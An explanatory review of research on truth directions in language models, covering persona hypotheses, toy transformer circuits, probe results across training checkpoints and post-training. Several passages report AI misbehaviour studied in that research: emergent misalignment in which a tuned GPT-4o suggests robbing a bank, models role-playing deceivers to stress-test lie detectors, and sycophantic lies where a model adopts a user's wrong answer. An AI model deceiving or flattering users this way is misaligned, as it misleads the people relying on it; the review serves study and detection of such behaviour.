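| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Tuning on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets, left truthfulness about the same or made it worse, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. The improvement also extended to whole categories that the tuning data left out, and tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as tuning on four fifths. Joshi and colleagues took the small amount of data needed as a sign that tuning selects a persona the model already has.

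The last column of the table covers 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, BIG-bench. The gain from true answers there is only about five points, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure. Most of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore be specific to TruthfulQA, which has well-known surface patterns. An audit of TruthfulQA, *judging by the cover*, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Joshi and colleagues added the BIG-bench questions because they knew that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA.

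The drop from 54.2% to 30.7% after tuning on false answers is harder to dismiss, because it did carry over to the second benchmark. Perhaps the model took on the role of an unreliable speaker. Or it may just have learned to accept whatever a question presupposes, which would lower its score on any set of questions about misconceptions.

### Arithmetic with reliable and unreliable speakers

Nobody can easily remove the reliable writers from the internet to see what happens. Joshi and colleagues therefore built a small artificial world in which they controlled who was reliable. Each training example is an equation with a speaker's name in front:

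A | x op y = z

Each operator has a true reading and a false one. For example, if the true reading is addition and the false one is subtraction, "3 op 2" equals 5 under the true reading and 1 under the false one. A truthful speaker uses the true reading 80% to 100% of the time, and an untruthful speaker uses it 0% to 20% of the time. The models were 4-layer transformers trained from scratch on only these equations, using next-token prediction.

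The first experiment had four speakers and between 8 and 20 operators. In one condition, speakers A and B were truthful on every operator and C and D on none. In the other, each speaker was truthful on a separate set of operators, so there was no group of generally reliable speakers. The researchers used half of the operators to train a probe at the "=" sign to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, then tested the probe on the other half. The probe had a higher F1 score when there was a truthful group, for every number of operators. Without the group, its scores varied widely from run to run.

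This result follows almost directly from the design. When A and B are always the reliable speakers, a probe can succeed on new operators by detecting the speaker's name, which is in the input, even if the model has not formed a feature for truthfulness.

A second experiment avoids this problem by testing the model's own predictions. Speakers A to C appeared with all four operators, while D to G appeared with only three. The experiment tested what the model would predict for D to G on the fourth operator, which had appeared only with A to C. D had been wrong on all three operators, G had been right on all three, and E and F fell in between.

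When A and B were truthful throughout and C was untruthful throughout, the model predicted that G would be right on the fourth operator and D would be wrong. Its predictions for E and F were much less consistent. When A, B and C were each right on only two operators, with little overlap, the pattern disappeared. The model even predicted that G, the most reliable speaker, would be wrong. The fully observed speaker most similar to G was wrong on the fourth operator, and the model apparently followed that example.

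So with the same architecture and the same kind of equations, whether the model formed a general expectation of reliability depended on how the speakers' errors were distributed. This is the paper's best evidence, and it supports the part of the hypothesis about the data.

The models learned which group a speaker belongs to, not which group is right, as they could with any two consistent systems of belief. The readings are arbitrary rules of similar difficulty. Under the true reading of one operator, for example, the answer is the first digit of x followed by the last digit of y + y. Krestnikov found a related effect without named speakers. When the choice among possible errors followed a rule that the model could learn, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 5 points above the 50% baseline to 7 points below it.

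Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the model first identifies the speaker and then computes one answer, or computes both answers and then chooses one. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false one, and tested both on the fourth operator.

| Speaker | True answer (%) | Control for true answer (%) | False answer (%) | Control for false answer (%) |
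|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (always wrong) | 92.7 | 47.8 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| E | 91.9 | 45.4 | 94.7 | 25.0 |
| F | 97.8 | 45.3 | 90.8 | 25.0 |
| G (always right) | 100 | 46.3 | 79.3 | 23.9 |

The controls are probes for the answer to an unrelated operation. Probes could recover both answers for every speaker, which suggests that the model computes both and chooses between them based on the speaker. If large models work in a similar way, tuning could change their truthfulness quickly, because it would only have to change which answer they choose.

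### Style or facts

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth co-occurrence hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis, with the persona corresponding to the hidden bit. The two accounts differ in the evidence available to the model. The arithmetic models were given the speaker's name, and real text provides clues such as tone and vocabulary. In the simplified texts of the co-occurrence account, a model can use only memorised facts.

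If a passage written in the style of an encyclopedia makes a false claim about chemistry, a model that relies on style would predict more true statements to follow, while one that checks the claim against its stored facts would predict more errors. The persona hypothesis is consistent with both models, since agreement on facts can be one of the features that truthful agents share. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and it means that a persona signal may or may not be a truth signal.

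Style is probably the easier cue to learn. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models judge sources, argues that training documents come without information about their origin, so models must tell sources apart mainly by superficial style. Ravfogel and colleagues hold that, with enough training, models also learn a truth dimension that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but they learn it more slowly.

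### Personas in current models

The broader idea that models simulate many characters is now fairly standard. In 2026 Anthropic described a general version, the persona selection model, in which the assistant is one of many characters that a model learns in pre-training. The truth signal could still be the same across characters, and recent tests suggest that it mostly is.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. A signal that registered only the speaker in the prompt would score both answers alike. A linear probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama, although several earlier probes did worse than chance. The successful probe had seen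 examples in which instructions demanded the false answer, so it could not treat obedience as a sign of truth.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing historical characters such as Darwin. In Llama 3.3 70B, light tuning to play a character raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The direction that marked what a character would endorse was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. More intensive character training shifted the score by 0.124, so the separation isn't complete. Both studies fit the finding from the arithmetic models that the true answer remains available while the speaker determines the output. But both used models with post-training, which usually rewards a consistent, honest assistant,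 so they are weaker evidence about what text prediction alone produces.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built on the 2023 paper more directly. They had small Llama models play deceptive and honest characters, and found that probes limited to the main differences between characters transferred better across datasets than probes on the full hidden states. One would expect this if deception in different settings involved similar personas.

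*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with models of up to 70 billion parameters, however, renews the worry about style. It examined cases in which a model says it does not know something. Llama gave the same sentence in 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and the persona directions did no better than random directions at telling them apart. The same was true of Qwen, with borderline results on Gemma and one success on Mistral. For this kind of lie, at least, the directions had mostly been tracking the wording of the denial.

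A more recent experiment resembles tuning Alpaca on false answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, and it became malicious in general. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. They found internal features that controlled the change. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, responded to morally dubious characters in web text. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Evidently, a persona can spread across topics without being defined by how truthful it is.

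Such personas involve more than writing style. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses to read, each preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The resulting differences in hidden states were similar across four unrelated fields, and about 82% of the shared part lay outside a comparable set of directions for style. Nadaf notes that the model had already been post-trained, so the origin of this structure is unclear. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

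## How a one-layer transformer learns to separate true from false

A network can learn to track truth only if some setting of its weights computes whether a statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues found such a setting in a transformer small enough to work through by hand, with a single layer and no feed-forward step.

### The text and the network

The training texts are the ones from the entropy calculation. Each has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. If the attributes are capitals, a text might be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". As before, both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Knowing whether the first statement is true helps it predict only the second attribute, because the second subject is random either way.

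For the mathematical analysis, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed most of the network by hand. Every subject and every attribute has its own dimension in the hidden state, so the vector e(France) is 1 in the "France" dimension and 0 everywhere else. Each of the three positions from which the model makes a prediction also has its own dimension. Other dimensions hold the output scores, one for every token that could come next. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the hidden state has 83 dimensions.

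Attention is uniform, which means that each token takes a plain average of the contributions from itself and all earlier tokens. The value matrix, W, determines what each token contributes, and it is the only part that training changes. The model adds the average to the token's own vector and then normalises the result, dividing it by its length so that every hidden state ends up with length 1. (Real transformers have similar steps, which keep the numbers in a stable range.) In symbols, the hidden state at position t is

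h(t) = N( e(z_t) + p(t) + (1/t) × [sum of W(e(z_s) + p(s)) over all positions s up to t] )

Here z_t is the token at position t, p(t) is the vector for that position, and N is the division by length. The model computes the output scores from h(t) and turns them into probabilities.

### What the trained matrix does

Ravfogel and colleagues trained W from zero with ρ at 0.8, and a regular structure appeared in its entries. Write g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, g⁻¹(y) for the subject that attribute y belongs to, and u(y) for the output dimension of y. The structure then comes down to two rules, with four positive coefficients:

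W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

The subject France raises the output score of Paris and subtracts France, and the attribute Paris does the reverse. The remaining entries depend only on position and favour whichever should come next, a subject or an attribute.

When France and Paris occur together, their contributions cancel. Those of France and Tokyo don't, because France contributes to the dimensions for France and Paris, while Tokyo contributes to the dimensions for Japan and Tokyo. Less cancels in a false statement, so the hidden state has a larger norm than it does for a true one.

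### A worked example

Suppose that all four coefficients are 1 and that the positional contributions cancel. At the attribute token, the model averages over two tokens, so each contribution counts for half. Before normalisation, the hidden state has these components:

| Component | "France, Paris" (true) | "France, Tokyo" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute token itself | 1 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 1 |
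| Subject: France | 0 | −½ |
| Subject: Japan | 0 | ½ |
| Output score: Paris | 0 | ½ |
| Output score: Tokyo | 0 | −½ |
| Squared length | 2 | 3 |
| Position 2 after normalisation | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

The squared length, which is the sum of the squared components, is 1 + 1 = 2 for the true pair and 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for the false one. Normalisation divides each component by the length, so the position component, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 0.71 after a true statement and 0.58 after a false one.

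A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones using only this component and a threshold of about 0.64. It would work for every subject and attribute, including pairs it was not fitted on, because the position component does not depend on what the statement is about. The component is otherwise constant, but it shrinks when the rest of the state grows, so its size reflects how much failed to cancel rather than truth itself.

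For other coefficients, the difference between the two squared lengths is ½(α₁α₂ + β₁β₂). The signal therefore needs both rules. If attributes contributed nothing, α₂ and β₂ would be zero and true and false pairs would have the same length, however well the model had memorised which capital belongs to which country. (The formulas in the paper's appendix leave out the averaging and would give a squared length of 6 for the false pair instead of 3. The figures here come from the model's defining equation, and the theorem holds either way.)

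### Why normalisation is needed

The central theorem is that a linear probe on the attribute token can separate true from false statements if the model uses normalisation and the squared lengths differ. Without normalisation, no linear probe on that token can separate them, whatever the coefficients are.

The proof of the first part uses four statements:

- France, Paris (true)
- Japan, Tokyo (true)
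- France, Tokyo (false)
- Japan, Paris (false)

Before normalisation, each hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The two true statements contain France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo once each, and so do the two false ones, so the two true states add up to the same vector as the two false states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its scores for the true pair must have the same total as its scores for the false pair. The totals would differ if both true statements scored above the probe's threshold and both false ones below it, so no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones before normalisation.

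The argument applies to any network that only adds up separate contributions from the subject and the attribute, whatever the structure of W. A statement here is true when the two match, and a sum of separate contributions can't express a match along a single direction. That requires a non-linear step, and the only one in this network is normalisation, the division by length. Larger transformers have others, such as feed-forward layers and trained attention, which can give different weights to different tokens. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that normalisation plays this role in them.

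### How the signal changes the next prediction

The truth signal helps the model at the second subject, where it predicts the second attribute. Another theorem shows that the model favours the correct attribute more clearly after a true statement than after a false one. Suppose the second subject is Italy. If the text began "France, Paris", the contributions of the first pair cancel and only Italy's remain, so Rome has the highest score. If it began "France, Tokyo", France's contribution to the score of Paris remains, so Rome and Paris tie.

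The hidden state is also longer after the false statement, so normalisation lowers both scores. This makes the model's predictions more even, as raising the temperature would. The size of both effects follows from the defining equation. With 20 subjects, coefficients of 2, no positional contributions and scores scaled as in the experiments, the probability of Rome is 77% after "France, Paris" and 30% after "France, Tokyo", where Paris also gets 30%. If the two hidden states had the same length, the tie alone would lower Rome to 44%, so most of the drop comes from the failure to cancel and the rest from normalisation.

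After a false statement, the ideal prediction gives each of the 20 attributes a probability of 5%. The toy circuit's prediction becomes less confident but remains far from this ideal, because it still favours two memorised attributes, one of which belongs to the wrong country.

### How training produces the circuit

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that ordinary training leads to this structure in an even simpler model, without positional vectors. Three large training steps are enough to produce it, up to errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows. Two of the steps train the model to predict the first attribute, and one trains it to predict the second.

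1. The first step stores the facts, so that France raises the score of Paris.
2. In the second step, normalisation begins to matter. Because the model divides by the length of the state, anything else in the state dilutes the score of the correct attribute. The largest such item is the subject's own vector, and training reduces it by having France subtract France.
3. In the third step, the model has to predict Rome from "France, Paris, Italy". Whatever France left in the state now dilutes the score of Rome. In true texts France always comes with Paris, so training can remove the leftovers by having Paris cancel them.

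The larger simulation learned the blocks in a similar order, starting with the link from subjects to their attributes and ending with the link from attributes back to subjects.

The cancellation in the third step comes almost entirely from true texts, which changes what the toy model implies about the byproduct explanation. False texts contribute almost nothing to any of the three steps in the proof, because their attributes are random and average out. The circuit cancels information that has already been used, and it detects false statements because the cancellation fails for them. According to the theory, the same structure should arise even when ρ is 1, meaning that the training text contains no false statements. It did arise in experiments with this version, and the trained model separated true statements from false ones.

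When ρ is 1, there is no uncertainty about the hidden bit, so the entropy incentive is zero. A truth direction can therefore appear even when judging truth does not improve the network's predictions. This fits the word "byproduct" even better than the usual argument does, but it depends on the uniform attention that Ravfogel and colleagues built in. Uniform attention forced the model to average in the first statement, so the model had to learn to cancel that statement's contribution.

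### Training every part of the network

The main experiments removed that restriction. The model still had one layer, one attention head (a single attention pattern) and no feed-forward step, but training now adjusted everything, including the attention and the vectors for subjects and attributes. There were 512 subjects and 512 attributes, the hidden state had 256 dimensions, and 99% of the texts were true. Training ran for 50,000 batches of 128 texts. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes on equal numbers of true and false texts, and averaged the results over five runs.

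Training went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1, even in false texts, where that attribute almost never came next. It kept making these confident mistakes for thousands of batches. At around 7,500 batches, after the model had seen nearly a million texts (about 10,000 of them false), a linear truth signal appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false texts.

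This order makes sense, because the model must store a fact before it can tell whether a statement matches it. The long delay also fits how little tracking truth reduces the loss. When 99% of texts are true, memorising the facts removes nearly all of the avoidable loss, and tracking truth removes only about another 0.08 bits per text.

The circuit closely resembled the one in the toy model. The second subject attended about equally to the first subject and the first attribute. A probe could separate the two classes only after normalisation. Before normalisation, it did no better than always guessing the more common class. The main difference was where the model stored its facts. Along the direction in which the learned vectors varied most, a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its attribute's vector, so a matching pair cancelled as soon as the model averaged them. When Ravfogel and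 colleagues froze the vectors at random values, the pattern in the matrix looked much like the toy model's. With trainable vectors, the pattern partly disappeared and the runs varied more.

### What happens when nearly all the text is true

They repeated the experiment with ρ between 0.5 and 1. The signal appeared later when a larger share of the texts was true, but it still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false. At that rate, tracking truth saves just 0.011 bits per text, so even a very small incentive can be enough in this setting. That is still about 40 times the 0.0003 bits one can estimate from MAVEN-FACT, an incentive smaller than any the runs tested, though MAVEN-FACT's labels don't measure truth.

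With only true texts, the fully trained model developed no truth signal, unlike the toy version. It learned to attend only to the second subject and ignore the first statement. Ravfogel and colleagues explain this by showing that, once the model has learned the facts, training on true texts shifts attention towards the second subject. The first statement can only interfere with predicting the second attribute, and a model that can ignore it doesn't have to learn to cancel the interference. They add that this does not explain why the signal emerges when some texts are false and attention is trainable.

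I think the paper's most useful comparison is between fixed and trainable attention. When attention was fixed to include the first statement, a truth signal arose even though it didn't help prediction. When attention was trainable, the signal arose only if false texts made the first statement informative. Real models also learn where to attend, so the trainable version is the better guide to them, and it supports the view that a truth signal arises only when it improves prediction. However, attending to earlier statements usually helps a real model in many other ways, and the model might learn to cancel information it no longer needs. Nobody seems to have tested whether that happens.

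### Model size and depth

The signal survived changes in the number of facts and in the width of the hidden state, with one exception. Ravfogel and colleagues report these AUROCs at the second subject at the end of training, with ρ at 0.99:

| Number of subjects | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
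| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The narrowest models never did better than chance. The others did well even with far more subjects than dimensions, so the mechanism doesn't seem to need a separate dimension for every token, even though the toy model had one. At every width from 64 up, the signal was weaker when there were more facts.

The toy theorem also predicts a signal at the first attribute, but the trained one-layer models had very little there, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62. A model with trainable attention can compare the subject and attribute directly at the second subject, the only place where the comparison improves a prediction.

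In four out of five runs with three layers, the model computed the truth signal at the first attribute, which attended to its subject in the first layer. The second subject then copied the signal in the next layer, before the model predicted the second attribute. In the remaining run, the model made the comparison at the second subject, as a one-layer model does. The same training objective can therefore put the signal at different tokens depending on the random starting point, so a probe at only one token might miss it.

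### Small transformers trained on sentences

The texts so far were strings of arbitrary symbols. For a more realistic test, Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences about relations such as where someone was born or what language they speak. They made false versions by replacing the attribute with another from the same relation, so a false birthplace was still a place. Each training text joined two sentences that were either both true or both false, and 99% of the texts were true.

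The models were small but had the usual parts of a transformer, including feed-forward steps and two attention heads per layer. They varied in depth, up to nine layers, and each learned a single relation. The models again memorised quickly, then developed a linear truth signal and became less confident in their predictions in false texts. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The speed of memorisation hardly varied between runs, but the time the models took to become less confident in false texts varied considerably.

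In a one-layer model trained on data about where people work, the probe's score rose early, fell and then rose again. Probing a model at only one point in training could therefore mislead researchers about whether it would develop the signal.

These runs show that the two phases don't require a stripped-down network or one-token facts. They are limited evidence about natural text, because the researchers still made neighbouring sentences share their truth value every time. They also don't show which part of the network created the separation, since feed-forward steps could have done what normalisation does in the toy model.

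### How much carries over to larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as a proof of concept, and several of its simplifications matter especially for the question of truth.

Each model learned only one relation, so none had to work out which of a subject's attributes a text was about. France, for example, has a capital, a currency and a president, and a model has to know which one is meant before it can check the answer. The researchers suggest mixing relations as a next step and leave open whether the signal carries over from one relation to another. There is some reason to expect that it would, because any mismatch makes the hidden state longer, whatever the relation, so one component could in principle detect them all. But the experiments did not test this, and the findings in large models are interesting because they involve a truth direction shared across topics.

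The false attributes were also drawn uniformly at random from all the possibilities or, in CounterFact, from the same relation, so no false pair appeared often enough for the model to memorise it. Real falsehoods can be repeated much more often. If many texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would probably store Sydney as well as Canberra, and "Australia, Sydney" might then partly cancel too. This would weaken the signal for popular misconceptions, where it would be most useful. Krestnikov found a similar limit in the outputs of small models trained on consistent false rules.

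Real text also contains logical connections that pairs of subjects and attributes leave out. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and nobody is both alive and dead. Checking such claims takes more than comparing the stated attribute with a stored one.

There is only indirect evidence on whether larger models use a similar circuit. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested 14 small pretrained models on CounterFact. In every model, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention output predicted it better than feed-forward output did. This fits a circuit in which attention brings the subject and attribute together, but attention could also just be copying information about truth from an earlier token.

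*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports how far right and wrong one-token answers moved the hidden state from where it had been before the answer. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the average distances differed by at most 5.5%, and the answers differed mainly in the direction of the movement. This is compatible with the toy circuit, which depends on the length of the resulting state rather than the distance moved. In the worked example, Paris and Tokyo both move the state a distance of 2 from where it was at France, before normalisation, but the resulting states have different lengths.

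The toy model normalises the hidden state itself, whereas many large models normalise only a copy at the start of each step and leave the residual stream unchanged. This difference makes it harder to apply the toy model's result to them. Probes usually read the residual stream, so a signal from normalisation would appear there only if a later step read the normalised copy and wrote the result back. This is possible, but in Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation between true and false statements. They regard their circuit as one mechanism that can produce a truth direction, and expect larger models to have additional or different ones.

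## When the signal appears in the training of large models

The small models memorised their facts first and developed a truth signal much later. To see whether large models do the same, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Most companies release only the finished model, but a few research groups also release checkpoints. Researchers can fit a new probe to each checkpoint and see when the probes start to work.

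### The Pythia checkpoints

Ravfogel and colleagues did this with Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained only on text. They joined four statements from CounterFact and made the context before the last one either entirely true or entirely false. At the last statement, they measured three things for each of 15 checkpoints:

- Memorisation is the share of cases in which the model's most probable next token was the correct one.
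- The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was about that token after false context than after true context.
- The probe's AUROC is how well a linear probe could tell from the hidden states whether the context was true.

| Training step | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
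| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

At step 0, when the weights were random, the AUROC was 0.383, so the signal came from training. A score that far below chance also suggests that the measurements are noisy. The AUROC later dipped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. Differences of a few hundredths between checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

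Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases in the small models, with a more gradual second phase. The probe performed at chance while the model knew almost none of the facts, and the entropy gap kept growing after memorisation had nearly levelled off. Between steps 80,000 and 143,000, memorisation rose by 6% and the entropy gap by 24%.

The order of events is much less clear than in the small models, though, because memorisation and the truth signal rose almost together. By step 3,000, memorisation had reached 28% of its final level, and the probe's lead over chance 26% of its final size. By step 20,000, the figures were 75% and 77%. The entropy gap was ahead of memorisation at first, reaching 42% of its final size by step 3,000.

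The signal also built up gradually over many layers, and not at a single normalisation step as in the one-layer model.

### Why the phases might overlap

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a large model encounters new facts throughout training. The small models were trained repeatedly on the same few hundred facts, so they could finish memorising them before the next phase began.

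Some evidence suggests that large models learn different facts at different times. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), taken after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. It tested when a simple linear map could take a subject's hidden state to the right attribute, such as from a country to its capital. Such a map very likely existed once the relation's subjects and attributes had appeared together often enough in the training text, however early in training that was. A model would therefore learn common relations long before rare ones.

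The two phases could produce the Pythia curves in two ways. Each fact might go through both phases on its own schedule, so averaging over many facts would blur the phases together. Or the model might need to learn only once how to compare a statement with a stored fact. After that, it could check statements about each new fact as soon as it had stored that fact, and the probe's score would rise with the number of stored facts. Telling these apart would require grouping the facts by when the model learned them and probing each group separately, but the Pythia study reports only averages.

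Other researchers have found different phases in the training of the same models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many dimensions the hidden states of Pythia and OLMo models effectively use. After a short warm-up, this number grew and then shrank. In the Pythia models, memorisation peaked late in the growth phase, while accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly in the shrinking phase. By "memorisation", the paper means that the model's predictions follow the frequencies of short phrases in its training text. In 89% of cases, the matching phrase was at most five tokens long. Ravfogel and colleagues use the word for recalling facts, which is closer to what TriviaQA tests. Li, Agrawal and colleagues didn't use a truth probe, so their results don't show whether a truth signal appears in either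 phase.

### An early rise on TruthfulQA

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. It used 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, and fitted a separate linear probe to each of the model's 32 layers at each checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per property. The truth probes classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false, using the hidden state at the last token.

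Accuracy rose early in training and fluctuated after that. Qian and colleagues concluded that a model can already distinguish true from false statements early in pretraining. This would fit the byproduct view well, since Amber had not yet undergone any post-training.

However, many of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, so a probe could score well just by detecting negations, as soon as the model represents the word "no". The study also split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so answers to the same question could end up in both. Either problem could make the signal seem to appear earlier than it did.

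*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the point at which a signal seems to appear depends on the test sentences. The study probed for moral content instead of truth in 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. When paired sentences differed by a single loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", probes began to work at step 1,000 and averaged about 95% accuracy across the layers by step 4,000. Probes began to work only at about step 5,000 when the moral difference depended on how mild words combined, as when someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

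A step in either run covers roughly two million tokens, so the two runs are loosely comparable. By the time the single-word moral probe was close to its ceiling, the Pythia truth probe was only slightly above chance. This makes sense if a probe can detect a loaded word almost directly from the input but can detect a false statement only after the model has stored the relevant fact.

Reblitz-Richardson also objects that accuracy near its ceiling can't show further change, citing the study of Amber as an example, and proposes instead measuring how much random noise must be added to the hidden states to make the probe fail. This measure kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, but correcting for the size of the hidden states removed much of that change. A more direct solution is to use statements difficult enough that the probe's accuracy never reaches its ceiling.

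### A harder test on OLMo

Wu and Wei (2026) built such a dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. It contains up to a million short statements about 37 relations, in pairs that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false answer is always true of someone else, so the probe can't succeed by recognising odd answers. Most of these facts are fairly obscure, which leaves room for the signal to improve as the model learns more.

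They fitted linear probes to checkpoints of two OLMo-3 models. They report the error, which is 1 minus the AUROC. Converted to AUROC, the results with a million labels are:

| Point in training | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the first stage | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| End of the second stage | 0.895 | not reported |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
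| After post-training | 0.904 | 0.938 |

The first stage of the 7B model's training lasted about 1.4 million steps. By step 10,000, less than 1% of the way through, the probe already had 61% of the lead over chance that it would have at the end of the stage.

Qian and colleagues were therefore right that a truth signal appears early, but sufficiently hard tests show that it also keeps improving for a very long time. This is roughly what we would expect if the signal depends on stored facts, since a model learns common facts quickly and obscure ones slowly. The results don't show a separate phase in which the signal appears, but the first checkpoint may come after such a phase.

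A million labels is far more than most studies use. With 1,000 labels, the AUROC of the released 7B base model was about 0.79 instead of 0.889, so some of the information takes many examples to find.

The signal is also stronger in larger base models. A more elaborate probe, which reads every layer and token, rose in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters).

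### What post-training does to the signal

Post-training improved the OLMo-3 probes slightly, and nearly all of the gain came from the first step, supervised tuning on example responses. With only 1,000 labels, the gain was larger, from an AUROC of about 0.79 to between 0.84 and 0.86 in the 7B model. This suggests that post-training mainly makes the signal easier to find, rather than adding information. Part of the gain may come from the format, because Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message, which is more familiar to a tuned model.

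Post-training seems to change the truth direction little for plain facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the difference-of-averages truth directions of base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found them very similar. They then applied a probe fitted on the Llama base model to the tuned Instruct model without refitting it. For each row below, they fitted the probes on the other five datasets.

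| Test statements | Instruct model, its own probe (%) | Instruct model, base model's probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On average, the borrowed probe did slightly better than the model's own. The same method did find an expected difference in the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%.

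The prompts contained four solved examples, and Du and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the shared direction may partly encode the answer the model is about to give, not only a judgment it makes while reading.

In the Amber study, Qian and colleagues computed a steering vector from true and false TruthfulQA answers at a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, then added it to the hidden states of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%. A vector computed from the chat model itself raised it to 70%. The vector from the checkpoint may capture TruthfulQA's style of answer as well as truth, but the model had learned whatever it captures before post-training.

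### Answers that please the user

Post-training matters more when a model gives a false answer to agree with someone. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They compared these cases with ones where the user preferred the answer the model had originally given.

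They fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements, including facts, definitions, logic and fiction, and tested them on the sycophantic answers:

| Llama model | Base, AUROC | Chat, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

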